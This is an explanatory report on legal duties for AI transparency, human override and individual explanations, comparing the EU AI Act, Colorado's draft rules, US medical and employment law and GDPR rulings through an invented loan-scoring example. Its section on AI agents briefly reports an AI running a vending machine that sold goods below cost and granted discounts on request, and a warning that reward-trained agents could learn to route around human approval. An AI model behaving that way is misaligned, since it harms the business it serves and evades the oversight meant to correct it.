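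A company can take over the developer's role, for instance by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying it, or turning a general-purpose tool into a high-risk one. The original developer must then cooperate. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original developer clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A bank that ignores such a statement when it repurposes a chatbot may therefore get none of the documents it needs.

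Colorado's draft Rule 4 defined a "midstream developer" as one that builds another company's covered system into its own covered product. That developer had to make reasonable efforts to get the original developer's documents, and then make them available to its customers. The draft's example was a company that builds an application on other firms' language models and sells it to customers who add their own data.

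Forwarding the original documents preserves warnings that a company in the middle might otherwise soften. But the bank may end up with one document about a language model and another about a scoring model, and nothing about how the two behave together. The bank needs to understand that combination, because the software could misread a payslip and then score the applicant on the wrong income. The EU approach is better here, at least on paper, because one developer has to document the whole system. Forwarding also achieves nothing if the original developer had no duty to write the documents.

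### Trade secrets

A developer may not want the bank to know exactly how its model works, since the bank could build its own or pass the details to a competitor.

Colorado lets developers withhold some information. Under the August draft of Rule 5, they could do so only if the information was a trade secret or another law protected it, and they had to state their legal authority. They also had to meet the duty another way, without revealing the secret. The developer of the loan scorer could keep the exact weights secret, but it would still have to tell the bank that scores are unreliable for people who have recently changed jobs.

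Article 13 of the AI Act contains no exception for trade secrets. Article 25 protects them when an original developer has to help a company that has taken over its role, but not in ordinary instructions for use. Developers have less need for an exception in Article 13 because the information it lists for deployers does not include the model's internal logic. That logic belongs in the technical documentation, and Article 78 requires the authorities who see it to respect its confidentiality.

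The conflict is over individual explanations. Crenshaw objects to a provision in Colorado's October draft that would let people obtain their own scores, arguing that someone could use disclosed scores to work out a model's logic. One applicant would learn very little from one score. The bank could copy the model much more easily because it has thousands of applications with matching scores, whether or not the developer explains any of them. Secrecy is therefore a reasonable ground for withholding weights or source code, but a weak one for refusing to tell the bank which factors lowered a particular score.

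### Medical software in the United States

US law makes explanation a condition for exempting some clinical software from medical device regulation. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines. It must provide support or recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

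The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. It recommends a plain-language description of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of any clinical validation. It also advises developers to show relevant patient information, including any data that are missing or unusual.

A tool that recommends a lower drug dose could meet the fourth condition by showing the patient's kidney results and the guideline that links them to the dose, both of which the doctor can check. The condition will be much harder to meet for a tool that combines hundreds of measurements into a risk score, because a general description of the model does not let a doctor retrace how it produced one patient's score.

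This test is stricter about explanation than either Article 13 or Colorado's draft, since a developer that wants the exemption cannot argue that explanation was not "applicable". It is also optional, because a developer with an opaque model can instead accept regulation as a device and try to show the FDA that the product is safe and effective. The test depends on whether the software is meant to be relied on, so a developer could satisfy it even if busy doctors accepted every recommendation without looking at the reasons.

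### A usable instruction sheet

The table gives seven lines from an instruction sheet for the loan scorer, each first in a vague form and then in one that a loan officer could use. The sheet and all its figures are invented. "Colorado" refers to the Act's five disclosures and its duty to report changes, unless the table names the draft rules.

| Vague | Usable | Legal item |
|---|---|---|
| "Supports credit decisions." | "Estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a home loan. Do not use it for business loans or to set interest rates." | AI Act, Art. 13(3)(b)(i); Colorado, intended and inappropriate uses |
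| "Highly accurate." | "In tests on 40,000 past loans, 87% of applicants who scored between 0.85 and 0.90 repaid. Accuracy fell when interest rates rose quickly." | Art. 13(3)(b)(ii); Colorado, known limitations |
| "Results may vary between groups." | "Among self-employed applicants in the same band, 94% repaid. The score is too low for many of them." | Art. 13(3)(b)(v), "when appropriate"; Colorado, known limitations |
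| "Ensure good data quality." | "Use the account balance on the day of application. The software treats a blank field as zero, so fill every field before scoring." | Art. 13(3)(b)(vi), "when appropriate"; Colorado, draft Rule 5 on data the system requires |
| "Interpret results with care." | "The screen lists the three inputs that lowered the score most. Check them against the file. They do not tell the applicant what to change." | Art. 13(3)(b)(iv) and (vii), "where applicable"; Colorado, draft Rule 5 on primary factors, "should" |
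| "Keep a human in the loop." | "If income has changed in the last six months, read the payslips before opening the score. Select 'Decide without score' to set it aside." | Art. 13(3)(d), which refers to Art. 14; Colorado, instructions for human review |
| "We update the system regularly." | "Version 4.2 replaced 4.1 on 3 June. Each log entry shows the version, inputs and score. Review refusals by age group every month." | Art. 13(3)(e) and (f), the latter "where relevant"; Colorado, material changes and monitoring |

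"Highly accurate" clearly falls short of Article 13, which calls for the metrics used in testing. "Interpret results with care" is harder to challenge, because the developer can say that its model offers nothing more specific, so the requirement did not apply. The guidance that would help the officer most with an individual refusal therefore has the weakest legal support.

The usable version also takes more work, because the developer has to collect enough loan records from self-employed applicants and test the system on them separately before it can write the line about them. There are also facts the developer can't provide because it doesn't know them, such as what cut-off the bank will choose, or whether an officer with ten minutes per application can read payslips first.

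A developer could also write the usable version without properly testing the system. A loan officer can't tell whether the 94% figure came from a careful test or a guess. The signed test reports would show which, but they are in the technical documentation, which Article 13 gives the bank no right to see. Only someone who can compare the instructions with those reports can tell whether the developer has complied with the law.

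## Legal texts: what must be written down about human override

According to the sample instruction sheet, loan officers select "Decide without score" to set a score aside. The sheet doesn't cover whether they need a manager's permission, how long they have before the bank sends the refusal letter, or what to do about letters it has already sent.

The AI Act requires developers to plan for override before they sell a system. Colorado's rules mainly govern what a bank does when a refused applicant asks for a person to review her case. A new California law covers employers that discipline or dismiss people based on a system's output.

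### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14, the EU AI Act's *Human Oversight* provision, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The developer must enable overseers to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for malfunctions, so that a loan officer knows which applicants the software scores badly and can tell if refusals suddenly double;
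- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations to a person who decides;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

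The Act does not define "disregard", "override" or "reverse". On a natural reading, an officer disregards a score by deciding from the file alone, overrides it by approving someone the software would refuse, and reverses it by withdrawing a refusal that has already taken effect. Reversal needs the most preparation because the refusal may already have reached the applicant, her mortgage broker and the bank's records, so someone has to notify both people and correct the records.

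The developer also needs to consider what counts as a safe state. If the bank's database marks every application "not approved" until a score arrives, stopping the software could amount to refusing everyone in the queue. The developer would need to specify that unfinished applications go to an officer instead.

Article 14 sets no time limit and does not require overseers to give reasons or anyone to record overrides. The developer must give overseers the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The duty to document oversight measures comes from Article 13 and Annex IV.

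The rule is much stricter for remote biometric identification than for loan refusals, which no second person has to check. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match could do the most damage in those areas.

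### What the developer builds and what it leaves to the bank

Article 14 divides oversight measures into those the developer builds into the system, where technically feasible, and those the developer identifies for the deployer to carry out. The developer of the loan scorer could build in a delay before refusal letters go out, or hide the score until the officer has read the file. It could leave it to the bank to limit how many files an officer handles in a day.

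The developer may use "either one or both" types of measure, but the same article requires the system's own design to allow effective oversight. That requirement counts against a literal reading of "either one or both", which would let the developer leave everything to the bank. A bank that cannot change the software cannot add a stop function to it, so it makes sense for the developer to build whatever the bank cannot.

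According to the German engineering association VDE, Article 26 requires the bank to follow the instructions for use, carry out the oversight measures, make sure that the input data suits the system's purpose, suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise, and assign competent overseers with the authority to act. A loan officer with 400 applications waiting can hardly suspend the scorer, so the bank has to name someone who can and tell the officers how to reach them.

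Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, explains Article 14 in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025). The agency lets the deployer choose how much autonomy the system has, and expects the developer to build the mechanisms for that choice. It usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, because harm may be hard to undo. This recommendation is debatable, since reviewers may approve actions without checking them.

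AESIA's most useful suggestion is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether overseers notice. In its example, a system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income, and the official has to mark the error and enter the right amount. The developer supplies the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training, but never on live cases. A bank could test its officers in the same way by showing them a score of 0.95 for an applicant who has missed three payments. Officers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual, so the results would somewhat overstate how well they catch errors in normal work.

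The guide also lists 32 documents that developers and deployers could produce. Twenty-four of them deal with the Act's other requirements, such as data governance and cybersecurity. The other eight include manuals for the forced-error mode and the stop mechanism, but no item specifically calls for a list of signs that should prompt an override. A bank could therefore produce all 32 documents without telling its officers when to intervene.

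### The draft European standard

A European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is supposed to turn Article 14 into specific requirements. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Only the contents list is openly available. DIN sells the full draft from €105.20, and BSI has offered it to people who want to comment, through its page for *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*.

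The left column below gives headings from DIN's contents list. The right column suggests what each might mean for the loan scorer, since the headings show what subjects the draft covers but not what it requires.

| Heading in the draft | A question for the loan scorer |
|---|---|
| Identification of risk scenarios | What happens if the software reads a blank balance as zero? |
| Reaction timeframe | How long does an officer have between the score and the letter? |
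| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | What protects applicants if the software refuses them within a second? |
| Overload and conflict | What happens when an officer has 80 files waiting? |
| Testing for automation bias | Do officers notice scores that are plainly wrong? |
| Disregard, Override, Reverse | What does each function do to the file, the letter and the bank's records? |
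| Safe state transition | Where do unfinished applications go when someone stops the software? |

The reaction timeframe may be the most valuable addition, because an officer who learns of a problem after the letter has been sent can no longer prevent the refusal. The draft also separates retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. A section on measures for deployers has the heading "Limitations on residual risk", which suggests that developers could not leave unlimited risk for their customers to manage. The last part covers what goes into the instructions for use and the technical documentation.

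BSI says the standard is not specific to any sector, so a developer of credit software would still have to work out its own reaction times and risk scenarios.

As of early December, CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced whether the comment stage went well enough to skip the final vote. The Commission has so far listed only the quality management standard in the Official Journal, a listing it announced on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That listing does not help a developer show that its override functions comply with Article 14.

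The European Commission plans further guidelines on meeting the high-risk requirements, and comments on a separate international guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, closed in February, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November for more openness in how the standards bodies work. Her request seems reasonable, because a small developer has to pay to read a draft that may determine how it must build its product.

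### A second look in Colorado

Article 14 enables the bank's officer to override the system but gives the applicant no right to request an override. Colorado's Act lets people who receive an adverse decision that a covered system materially influenced request meaningful human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Rule 7.7 of the Colorado Department of Law's August draft set out how this review would work, but the final rules of 19 November may differ in detail.

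The draft required an independent reviewer, whenever feasible someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. Reviewers needed training in accurate and objective decision-making, in the information the system considers and in the subject itself, so a reviewer of loan refusals would have to understand lending. Upper management could not steer them, and the bank had to protect them from retaliation. They could not use ADMT to help with the review.

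The bank had to confirm a request within ten days and answer it within 45. Where possible, it had to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime. Its answer had to give the decision, the type of review, the factors considered and reasons specific to the evidence, so a paragraph about how the software generally works would not do. The bank also had to keep a record of:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training;
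- the times of the review;
- the evidence available, including anything the applicant sent;
- the reviewer's access to the system's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors;
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output;
- a written justification for that choice.

The fourth item connects the developer's documents to the individual case. If the developer never told the bank that scores are too low for self-employed people, or the bank never passed this on, the omission would appear in the record.

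The ban on using ADMT in the review is hard to reconcile with another part of the rule. If the system seemed to have malfunctioned, the review could include correcting it and running the decision again, which means using ADMT. The draft did not explain how both could apply. Perhaps the drafters wanted to stop reviewers from asking a chatbot to read the file for them, but still let a bank rescore an applicant after a repair.

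The applicant's request partly determined what the reviewer examined. Suppose a bank refuses three applicants and each asks for a review. The first says her recorded balance is wrong, so the bank corrects it and makes the decision again. The second sends a contract for a better-paid job that the software did not take into account, and the reviewer would probably have to weigh it. The third writes only that the decision seems unfair. In the draft's closest example to this third case, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold. The reviewer could then stop without examining the underlying evidence.

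So a poor explanation can lead to a poor review. The third applicant might also have had a new contract, but could not have known that the software ignored it.

The most doubtful sentence in the rule stated that a full reversal of the original decision "indicates that human review was meaningful". The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) reads this as making a reversal sufficient evidence of meaningful review. A reversal shows that the reviewer had the power to change the result, but not that they considered the case.

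Suppose 100 refused applicants ask for a review, and the bank was wrong about 20 of them. One reviewer reads nothing and reverses half the refusals at random, so about ten of the 50 reversals are correct. A second reviewer studies every file and reverses 20 refusals, 16 of them correctly. If reversals are taken as signs of meaningful review, the careless reviewer scores higher than the careful one, by 50 to 20. The careful reviewer also correctly confirmed 76 refusals, which the sentence does not count. The written justifications would be a much better test if somebody read them.

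A bank could avoid a review by proving that the review was not commercially reasonable. The relevant factors included the size and reversibility of the harm, the cost of the review and the bank's capacity. The draft presumed that review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, and gave the loss of a rented home as an example. A refused home loan might also qualify, though the bank could argue that the applicant can apply again.

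### Dismissals in California

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. The California Senate's press release, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), described it as the first law of its kind in the United States. The law applies to employers and gives developers no duties of their own.

According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, which the law does not define, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision.

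The corroboration can come from personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. It can also come from the same data that produced the output, which is a serious weakness. Suppose software recommends dismissing a delivery driver for 30 late deliveries. A manager counts 30 late deliveries in the delivery log and confirms the recommendation. This check would catch a counting error, but not a scanner set to the wrong time or a warehouse that loaded the van late every morning. An earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis, and would have handled this case better.

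The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output. The notice must also name a contact and mention the employee's right to a description of their data. The notice does not have to explain why the system flagged the employee, and the law gives the employee no right to a second review.

SB 947 does not specify a record of the review, but employers have a good reason to keep one. If someone proves in legal proceedings that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. The penalty is only $500 per violation, so other court remedies may matter more to a large company.

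### An override sheet for the loan scorer

The sheet below is an invented example of a single page that a loan officer could keep beside the screen. None of these laws prescribes such a page. The example combines what Articles 14 and 26 require with ideas from AESIA's guide and Colorado's draft.

| Question | Entry on the sheet | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Who may override? | Any trained loan officer may override the score for one application without asking a manager. The head of lending or the duty manager may stop the software for everyone. | Bank |
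| On what signs? | The applicant is self-employed or changed jobs in the last six months. The balance is blank or differs from the statement. The file contains strong evidence that the software does not use. Call the duty manager if the same error appears in three files. | Developer, from its tests; the bank adds its own |
| By which steps? | Read the payslips and statement, then note a provisional decision. Open the score. Correct any wrong data and rescore. If the score still conflicts with the evidence, select "Decide without score". | Developer for the functions, bank for the order |
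| Within what time? | The software holds every refusal letter for two working days. If nobody has reviewed the file by then, the letter stays on hold. | Developer builds the hold, bank sets its length |
| What about decisions already sent? | For one applicant, withdraw the refusal, tell her and correct the bank's records. For a fault in the software, list every refusal since the fault began and have an officer review each one. | Bank, with the affected versions and dates from the developer |
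| What does the log keep? | Model version, inputs, score and cut-off; the provisional and final decisions, with times; the officer's name and reasons. | Developer for the automatic entries, bank for the rest |

The sheet would work for the applicant whose $10,000 deposit a clerk failed to enter. The officer compares the recorded balance with her statement and corrects the figure, and the score rises above the cut-off. The officer does not need to override the system because correcting its data is enough.

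If the refusal letter went out automatically after two days, a busy officer would refuse applicants by doing nothing. Agreeing with the software would be quicker than disagreeing if officers had to write reasons only when they disagreed. Colorado's draft avoided this in its reviews by requiring a justification either way, and AESIA recommends recording both the system's proposed action and the person's final one.

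An officer can also override the software by refusing someone it would have approved. The sheet should require reasons for this too, because the officer may be prejudiced or mistaken. The applicant might have less protection in Colorado than if the software had scored her badly, since a favourable score probably did not influence the refusal.

Some refusals are reversed too late to undo the harm. If the applicant has already lost the house she wanted to buy, approving the loan will not get it back. The sheet can include an instruction for the officer to act before the bank sends the refusal letter, but only the bank can decide what it owes her afterwards.

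### AI agents that act in many steps

The override sheet is designed for an officer who has one decision to check. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI agents plan and carry out a series of actions using other software, often without asking a person to approve each step. A bank's agent might request payslips, query a credit bureau, run the scoring model and write to the applicant.

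If the agent takes 40 steps per application and the bank receives 200 applications a day, an officer who spent ten seconds on each step would need more than 22 hours to review one day's applications. Reviewing only the final decision is manageable, but it comes too late to stop earlier actions, such as an email asking the applicant's employer about her salary.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) illustrate the problem using an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. A supervisor who saw one discount might have thought it harmless, because the pattern became clear only over many sales.

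The two papers disagree about how well existing law suits AI agents. Nannini and colleagues think the AI Act already covers agents, and conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet its requirements if the agent's behaviour changes during use in ways nobody can trace. On this view, a developer should not put such a loan agent on the EU market as a high-risk system. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people, and argue that policymakers need to change their approach. They also doubt that regulators have the tools to monitor agents and step in. Both could be right, because even a strict rule has little effect if no authority can tell when a developer has broken it.

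Nannini and colleagues propose a twelve-step compliance process for developers and consider an inventory its foundation. The developer lists every external action the agent can take, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The bank could then attach override rules to actions. For example, the agent might be free to read files, need an officer's approval before contacting an employer or sending a refusal, and be unable to alter a recorded balance.

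They also want developers to enforce such limits outside the language model. An instruction not to contact employers may fail if the model misreads it or does not follow it, but no email can go out if the surrounding software has no permission to send it. The paper also warns that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, could lead agents to evade oversight. An agent rewarded for finishing applications quickly might learn to favour routes that do not trigger an officer's approval. The inventory would help only if it included those routes.

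There is little official guidance on agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had published nothing specifically about them by early 2026. The contents list of prEN 18229-3 does not mention agents, although its headings on alerts, reaction time and situations where real-time intervention is infeasible are relevant to them.

Stopping an agent is also harder than stopping a scoring model. If an officer interrupts an agent halfway through an application, it may already have ordered a credit check and told the broker to expect a refusal, but not yet saved its reasons. The developer therefore needs to specify, for each action in the inventory, whether the bank can undo it after a stop and who has to do so.

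## Laws and rulings on what the affected person must be told

A loan officer can correct a refusal without the applicant learning why the software scored her badly. To find out, she has to rely on other laws, most of which require an explanation from the bank rather than from the company that built the software.

The table compares five of these rights. "Adverse action" is the American legal term for a refusal or a similar decision against an applicant.

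| Right | What triggers it | Who answers | What the answer must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A request, after a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and expected consequences for the person |
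| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A request, if a credit check involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | An explanation of the assessment and of how the automated processing works |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A request, after a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
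| US adverse action notice | A refusal of credit | The lender | The specific principal reasons, plus details of any credit report used |
| Colorado, August draft of Rule 6 | An adverse decision that a covered system materially influenced | The deployer, within 30 days and without a request | The decision, the roles of the system and any human reviewers, the principal reasons, and how to correct data or ask for a review |

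The GDPR right looks the narrowest because it is limited to solely automated decisions, but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has made it considerably more useful in two rulings about credit scores.

### SCHUFA and the missing decision-maker

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan by grouping them with similar people and looking at how those people behaved. The CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) arose after a lender turned down a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted it to delete entries she believed were wrong.

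SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method. It refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the actual decisions. She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, lost, and went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. It was worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not decided anything, and the lender would not have the information to explain it.

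On 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly", in the wording of PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies*. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores, in which a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

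The ruling sets no percentage for "strongly". A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants below the cut-off surely relies strongly on the score. If its officers read the files and approved 40 of every 100, that would be much less certain.

Whether a developer owes the applicant an explanation depends largely on who runs the software. SCHUFA calculated each score itself and sold the result, so it owed the explanation. If a developer only licenses its software to a bank, which runs it on its applicants, the bank normally produces both the score and the refusal, so the applicant's claim is against the bank. The developer is then involved only through its contract with the bank.

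### What counts as an explanation

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone operator refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet gave her some explanation, telling her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the score it sent her suggested very good credit.

An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in October 2019. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing more. The woman went back to court. The new court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive at least:

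- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when a formula treats everyone aged 30 to 35 alike.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the answer. The Austrian court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

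On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made and of its result. However complex the system is, the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, concisely and in a way that is easy to understand. The person must be able to tell which of their data was used. The explanation is meant to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can hardly do without knowing the reasons for it.

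A formula alone does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed account of every step. Suppose a bank used this deliberately simple invented formula, with income and balance in thousands of dollars:

*score* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = 0.03 × *income* + 0.077 × *balance*

For an applicant with an income of $50,000 and a recorded balance of $4,000, *z* is 1.808 and the score is 0.86, below the bank's cut-off of 0.90. Most applicants could not work out from the formula why their score was too low, and a real model may have hundreds of inputs.

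"Equal weighting" is easy to read, but it fails as an explanation because it does not connect the woman's data to her result. In her case, it also did not fit the assessment on which the operator had acted. The CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached that assessment, including why the assessment differed from the score the company had sent her.

The judges suggested that the Austrian court could find the standard met if the woman was told how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. With the invented formula, the bank could tell its applicant that she would have got the loan with a balance of about $9,100. It could just as truthfully tell her that she would have got it with her existing balance and an income of about $63,000.

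The ruling does not specify which changes an organisation must describe, but the choice matters. If a clerk had failed to enter her $10,000 deposit, the answer about her balance might lead her to notice the mistake, but the answer about her income would not. To find out whether her age had played any part, she would still need the list of data used.

The ruling also does less to help people check whether an explanation is true. The Austrian court had asked whether the woman must receive enough information to do so. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It pointed out that she could check her own data, and see the credit profile produced about her, under the general right of access. But she could confirm that her data and score are correct without learning whether the explanation connecting them is accurate. In the title of a blog post, Metikoš (2025), a legal scholar who also wrote a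 case note on the judgment, called it a "Pyrrhic victory" for people contesting AI. That seems too gloomy, given how little Dun & Bradstreet had wanted to disclose. Still, an applicant who suspects that an explanation is false will usually need a regulator or a court to find out.

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines to turn these principles into practical instructions. They cover the content, timing and presentation of explanations, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). The authority planned to issue the final version later that year.

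### Who weighs a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported this defence because it generally ruled out access that would compromise a business or trade secret.

The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's personal data. Secrecy can limit what the person is told, but it should not lead to a refusal to provide any information.

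In the bank's case, a regulator might examine the model's exact weights and conclude that the applicant only needs to know that her balance counted most against her. The developer would keep the weights secret, and an independent body would have checked the explanation against the model. This is a sensible compromise, provided the regulator has staff who can understand the model.

It also takes longer than most people would spend on a dispute over a 10-euro phone contract. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision of October 2019 and the CJEU's ruling, and the case then had to return to the court in Vienna.

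### The fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about drivers. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

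Uber's automated systems deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the systems did this temporarily if they detected possible fraud or if customer ratings were too low, and that the deactivation could become permanent if ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The Dutch data protection authority found that these decisions broke the GDPR's ban on fully automated decision-making, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) adds that the authority found no human intervention in the decisions.

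Uber has stopped the conduct but disputes important parts of the case. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says its policies include human reviews and let drivers challenge suspensions. It said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

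That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it does not show how many drivers lost work because software suspected them of fraud. Good records of who reviewed each account, and when, should help settle the factual disagreement about permanent deactivations.

The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. The case is good evidence that regulators will enforce Article 22 outside credit scoring. The information breach, however, concerned Article 13 of the GDPR, which covers what organisations must tell people when they collect their data, so the case is weaker evidence of what an individual explanation must contain.

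In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may use automated decisions. PPC Land notes that the proposal would let an organisation automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

### Two newer rights in the EU

Article 18(8) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, gives loan applicants rights whenever a lender's assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer read the file carefully. This avoids much of the argument about whether a person or the software made the decision. An applicant can ask for human intervention, which includes giving her views and having the bank review the decision. According to GRIP, she can also obtain an explanation of both the assessment and how the automated processing works.

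Member states had to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported. Applicants get the right through national laws, so the details may vary between countries. The directive does not cover mortgages, so someone whose bank refuses her a home loan cannot rely on it.

The affected person may eventually be able to use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. It covers high-risk systems in every Annex III area except critical infrastructure, and it does not require the decision to be solely automated.

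Whether Article 86 applies yet is unclear. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which shows the law as amended in July 2026, marks no change to the article. It is in Chapter IX, which the Act's original timetable set to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems, but those are in Chapter III. Read literally, the Act therefore already grants the right to an explanation.

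However, Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are also in Chapter III. A bank that received a request today could reply, probably correctly, that none of its systems is legally high-risk yet. That reply will no longer be valid from 2 December 2027, except for older systems that the Act leaves out.

### How much Article 86 will add

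BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation, argues that an explanation must contain enough for someone to recognise a breach of the AI Act and complain to a regulator under Article 85. The explanation might need to reveal that nobody effectively supervised the system, or that the developer used biased data or failed to validate the model.

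BEUC thinks courts should interpret Article 86 of the AI Act the way the CJEU interpreted the GDPR in its Dun & Bradstreet ruling, by asking what people need the explanation for. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request. If official guidelines do not achieve this, it wants lawmakers to consider amending the law.

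AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) describes a smaller role for that right, which is set out in Article 86. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the SCHUFA ruling had already extended the GDPR to some decisions in which a person takes part. Developers can also argue that their systems are exempt from the high-risk rules. The paper suggests that people might find it easier to ask a national court for the system's technical documentation, logs and instructions than to use Article 86.

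AlgoSoc's argument about overlap has become stronger since 2024, because the Dun & Bradstreet ruling confirmed the right that the article could only predict. The Consumer Credit Directive now covers many ordinary loans too. But AlgoSoc also identifies a gap. The GDPR right may not apply when software flags benefit claimants for possible fraud and an official then investigates them, because a person makes the decision. It also doesn't apply when a system uses no personal data, such as one that works from anonymised location records. Article 86 could help in both situations.

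BEUC reads a lot into the words "main elements of the decision taken", which do not naturally include how the developer validated its model. Its argument is stronger for human oversight. A deployer has to explain the role of the AI system, and it can hardly do that honestly without describing what the human reviewer did. A refused mortgage applicant who learned that an officer had opened her file for 20 seconds after the score arrived would have good grounds for a complaint, even if she knew nothing about the training data.

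### Reasons for refusal in the United States

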